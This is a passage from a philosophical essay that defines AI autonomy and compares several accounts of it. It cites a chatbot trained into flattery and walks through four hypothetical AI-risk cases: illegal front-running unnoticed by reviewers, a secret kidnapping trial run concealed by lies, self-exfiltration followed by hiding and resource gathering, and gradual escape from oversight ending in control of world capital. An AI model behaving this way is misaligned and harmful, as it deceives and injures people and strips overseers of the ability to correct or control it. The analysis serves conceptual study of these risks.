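On the variation reading, whether the assistant is autonomous from its developer depends on how we treat its training. If the training is part of the background, the developer now offers nothing, so the assistant is autonomous from the developer. If the training is something the developer offers, the assistant is autonomous from the developer in almost nothing, because different training would have changed almost all of its decisions.

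The example of the soldier who followed a dawn order all day suggests that old input can still count. But not all of it seems to, since the teacher who taught a woman to read forty years ago has no say in which books she reads. The two cases differ in what the commander and the teacher were trying to achieve. We can therefore apply the rule for reports to training, and count training as input to a decision only to the extent that the developer shaped it to produce that decision.

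For example, Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In asking one, Claude isn't autonomous from Anthropic. Anthropic's past input also makes Claude less autonomous from its user, because Claude leaves her a choice it could have made itself. But an assistant can be autonomous from its developer in choosing which of a bookshop's queries to rewrite first, if the developer had no preference about the order.

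Training can be input to the assistant even though no assistant existed until the training produced one, because the training affects the decisions the assistant makes later. In the same way, a parent who raises a child to keep promises influences the promises the child makes as an adult. It is still useful to say separately that the assistant has received no input from its developer since its release, because that means the developer isn't redirecting the assistant now, whatever it did before.

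Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define autonomy differently. In a textbook quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), they write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own perceptions and learning. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input. Removing that input made the program more independent of them in how it played, but they had still decided that it should try to win.

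*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses a stricter idea of self-directedness, which combines freedom from outside control with generating one's own goals and means. By that standard, a goal instilled by a developer makes an assistant less self-directed, even if the developer no longer exists. Ferreira takes nearly the opposite view, that training doesn't matter and autonomy depends only on whether the developer kept any authority over how the assistant pursues its goals.

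Training can also produce goals that nobody wanted. *How to Count AIs* (2026) claims that AI agents already pursue their own goals, and cites a version of ChatGPT that learned to flatter users because positive responses earned it rewards. It flattered them so much that it encouraged dangerous ideas. If the developer didn't want this, then under the rule above the system was autonomous from the developer when it flattered people, even though the developer's rewards caused the flattery.

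A failure of training makes a system more autonomous from its developer, odd as that may seem, because the developer wasn't directing the system towards flattery. Similarly, the biologist wasn't directing her mutant bacterium when it swam away from the sugar. If the developer noticed the flattery and retrained the system to stop, the new behaviour would result from the developer's input. The flattery would also result from the developer's input if the developer noticed it and kept it because it brought customers back.

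The three accounts disagree most about the developer. Ferreira asks whether anyone holds a mandate, so the table's last column applies that question to each party separately.

| Is the assistant autonomous from... | Short definition | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Ferreira |
|---|---|---|---|
| its user? | Not in what it pursues, because she set the task. In how it pursues it, only where she gives no input. | To a degree that depends on the role its design gives her. | No. She can revoke its mandate, even if she never does. |
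| its developer? | Not where training aimed at a particular decision. Otherwise yes, unless the developer still intervenes. | No answer, unless the developer is also the user. | Yes, if the developer kept no authority over its goals. Training alone doesn't count. |
| a second AI system that assigns it subtasks? | Not in taking on the subtasks. | To a degree, because the second system is its user. | No. The second system passes on part of its own authority. |
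| its electricity supply? | The question doesn't apply to electricity. It is autonomous from the supplier, unless the supplier uses the power to steer it. | No answer, because neither is its user. | Yes. Being able to cut the power isn't authority over its behaviour. |

### Four harder cases

The bookseller's assistant does roughly what she asked. Four imaginary cases from discussions of AI risk involve systems that interpret their instructions more freely.

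A financial firm gives an AI model some money and tells it to trade on the market with that money only. The model can also see the firm's private data, and it profits by illegally trading ahead of the firm's own customers. Someone occasionally reviews the trades but notices nothing wrong. The firm chose the goal, but under the short definition the model is autonomous from the firm in choosing to exploit customers, because nobody suggested this and the reviews don't affect that choice.

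*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) allows an autonomous agent to receive external input, as long as the agent remains the main decision-maker. It does not count ordinary trading algorithms as autonomous, because they rigidly follow strategies that their firms programmed. The model in this case devises its own strategies, so it would probably qualify. For Ferreira it is delegated, and the hard question is whether a mandate that didn't mention customers' data allowed the model to use that data.

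In the next case, a criminal group tells a model to plan how to blackmail a government into freeing a prisoner. The model must keep the project secret and present its plan before carrying it out. It thinks of kidnapping an official but isn't sure this would work, so it arranges a trial run on a stranger and tells the people it hires that they are helping with a surprise party. The group decides the plan is too risky and shuts the model down, without knowing that the stranger is locked in a room.

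The group asked for secrecy, so the lie about the party partly reflects the group's input. The trial run doesn't, so the model was autonomous from the group in deciding on it. On Ferreira's account, though, the model was still delegated, because acting outside a mandate doesn't end the mandate. The model is hard to place in the five-level scheme. The group set it up to seek approval, which fits the fourth level, but it acted without approval, which suggests a different level.

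The last two cases involve instructions to be autonomous. Safety testers ask a partly trained model to build an autonomous version of itself. It secretly copies itself out of the laboratory, and the testers conclude that it has failed. The copy works out what an autonomous AI would do. Because people generally consider autonomous AIs unwise and many countries have banned them, the copy concludes that it must be malevolent and starts hiding and gathering resources.

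The testers gave input about whether to become autonomous, but none about hiding or gathering resources, which they would have tried to prevent. So the copy is autonomous from them in pursuing those later goals. The people whose warnings the copy read also influenced its conclusion, but unintentionally. The copy also goes beyond the fifth level, which requires an emergency off switch.

Ferreira's account is harder to apply to the copy. The testers never gave up their authority, but they can't exercise it over a copy they don't know exists. If being able to revoke a mandate means having the right to do so, the copy may still be delegated, but if it means having the practical ability, the copy is autonomous.

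In the final case, a system's builders tell it to choose its own goals. It begins with harmless ones, such as earning money and making its parts more reliable, and regularly asks for their approval. Within months, it rarely asks them anything, and they no longer know how to send it instructions. They say nothing about this because the system pays their company large dividends. Eventually it controls almost all the capital in the world.

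This system can be autonomous from its builders in pursuing each goal it chooses, even though everything it does follows from their instruction to choose goals for itself. The instruction doesn't favour any particular goal, so the system would have obeyed it just as well if it had chosen to study beetles. The system isn't autonomous from its builders in choosing goals for itself, however, because they told it to do that.

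The system doesn't become autonomous in all of these goals at once. While the builders still read its questions and might refuse, its early goals depend partly on their answers. As the builders disengage, its later goals depend on those answers less and less. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that a misaligned agent could exploit this kind of disengagement to gain autonomy. On Ferreira's account, the system is delegated until its mandate lapses. It is hard to say when that happens here, because the builders never revoke the mandate or hand over their authority.
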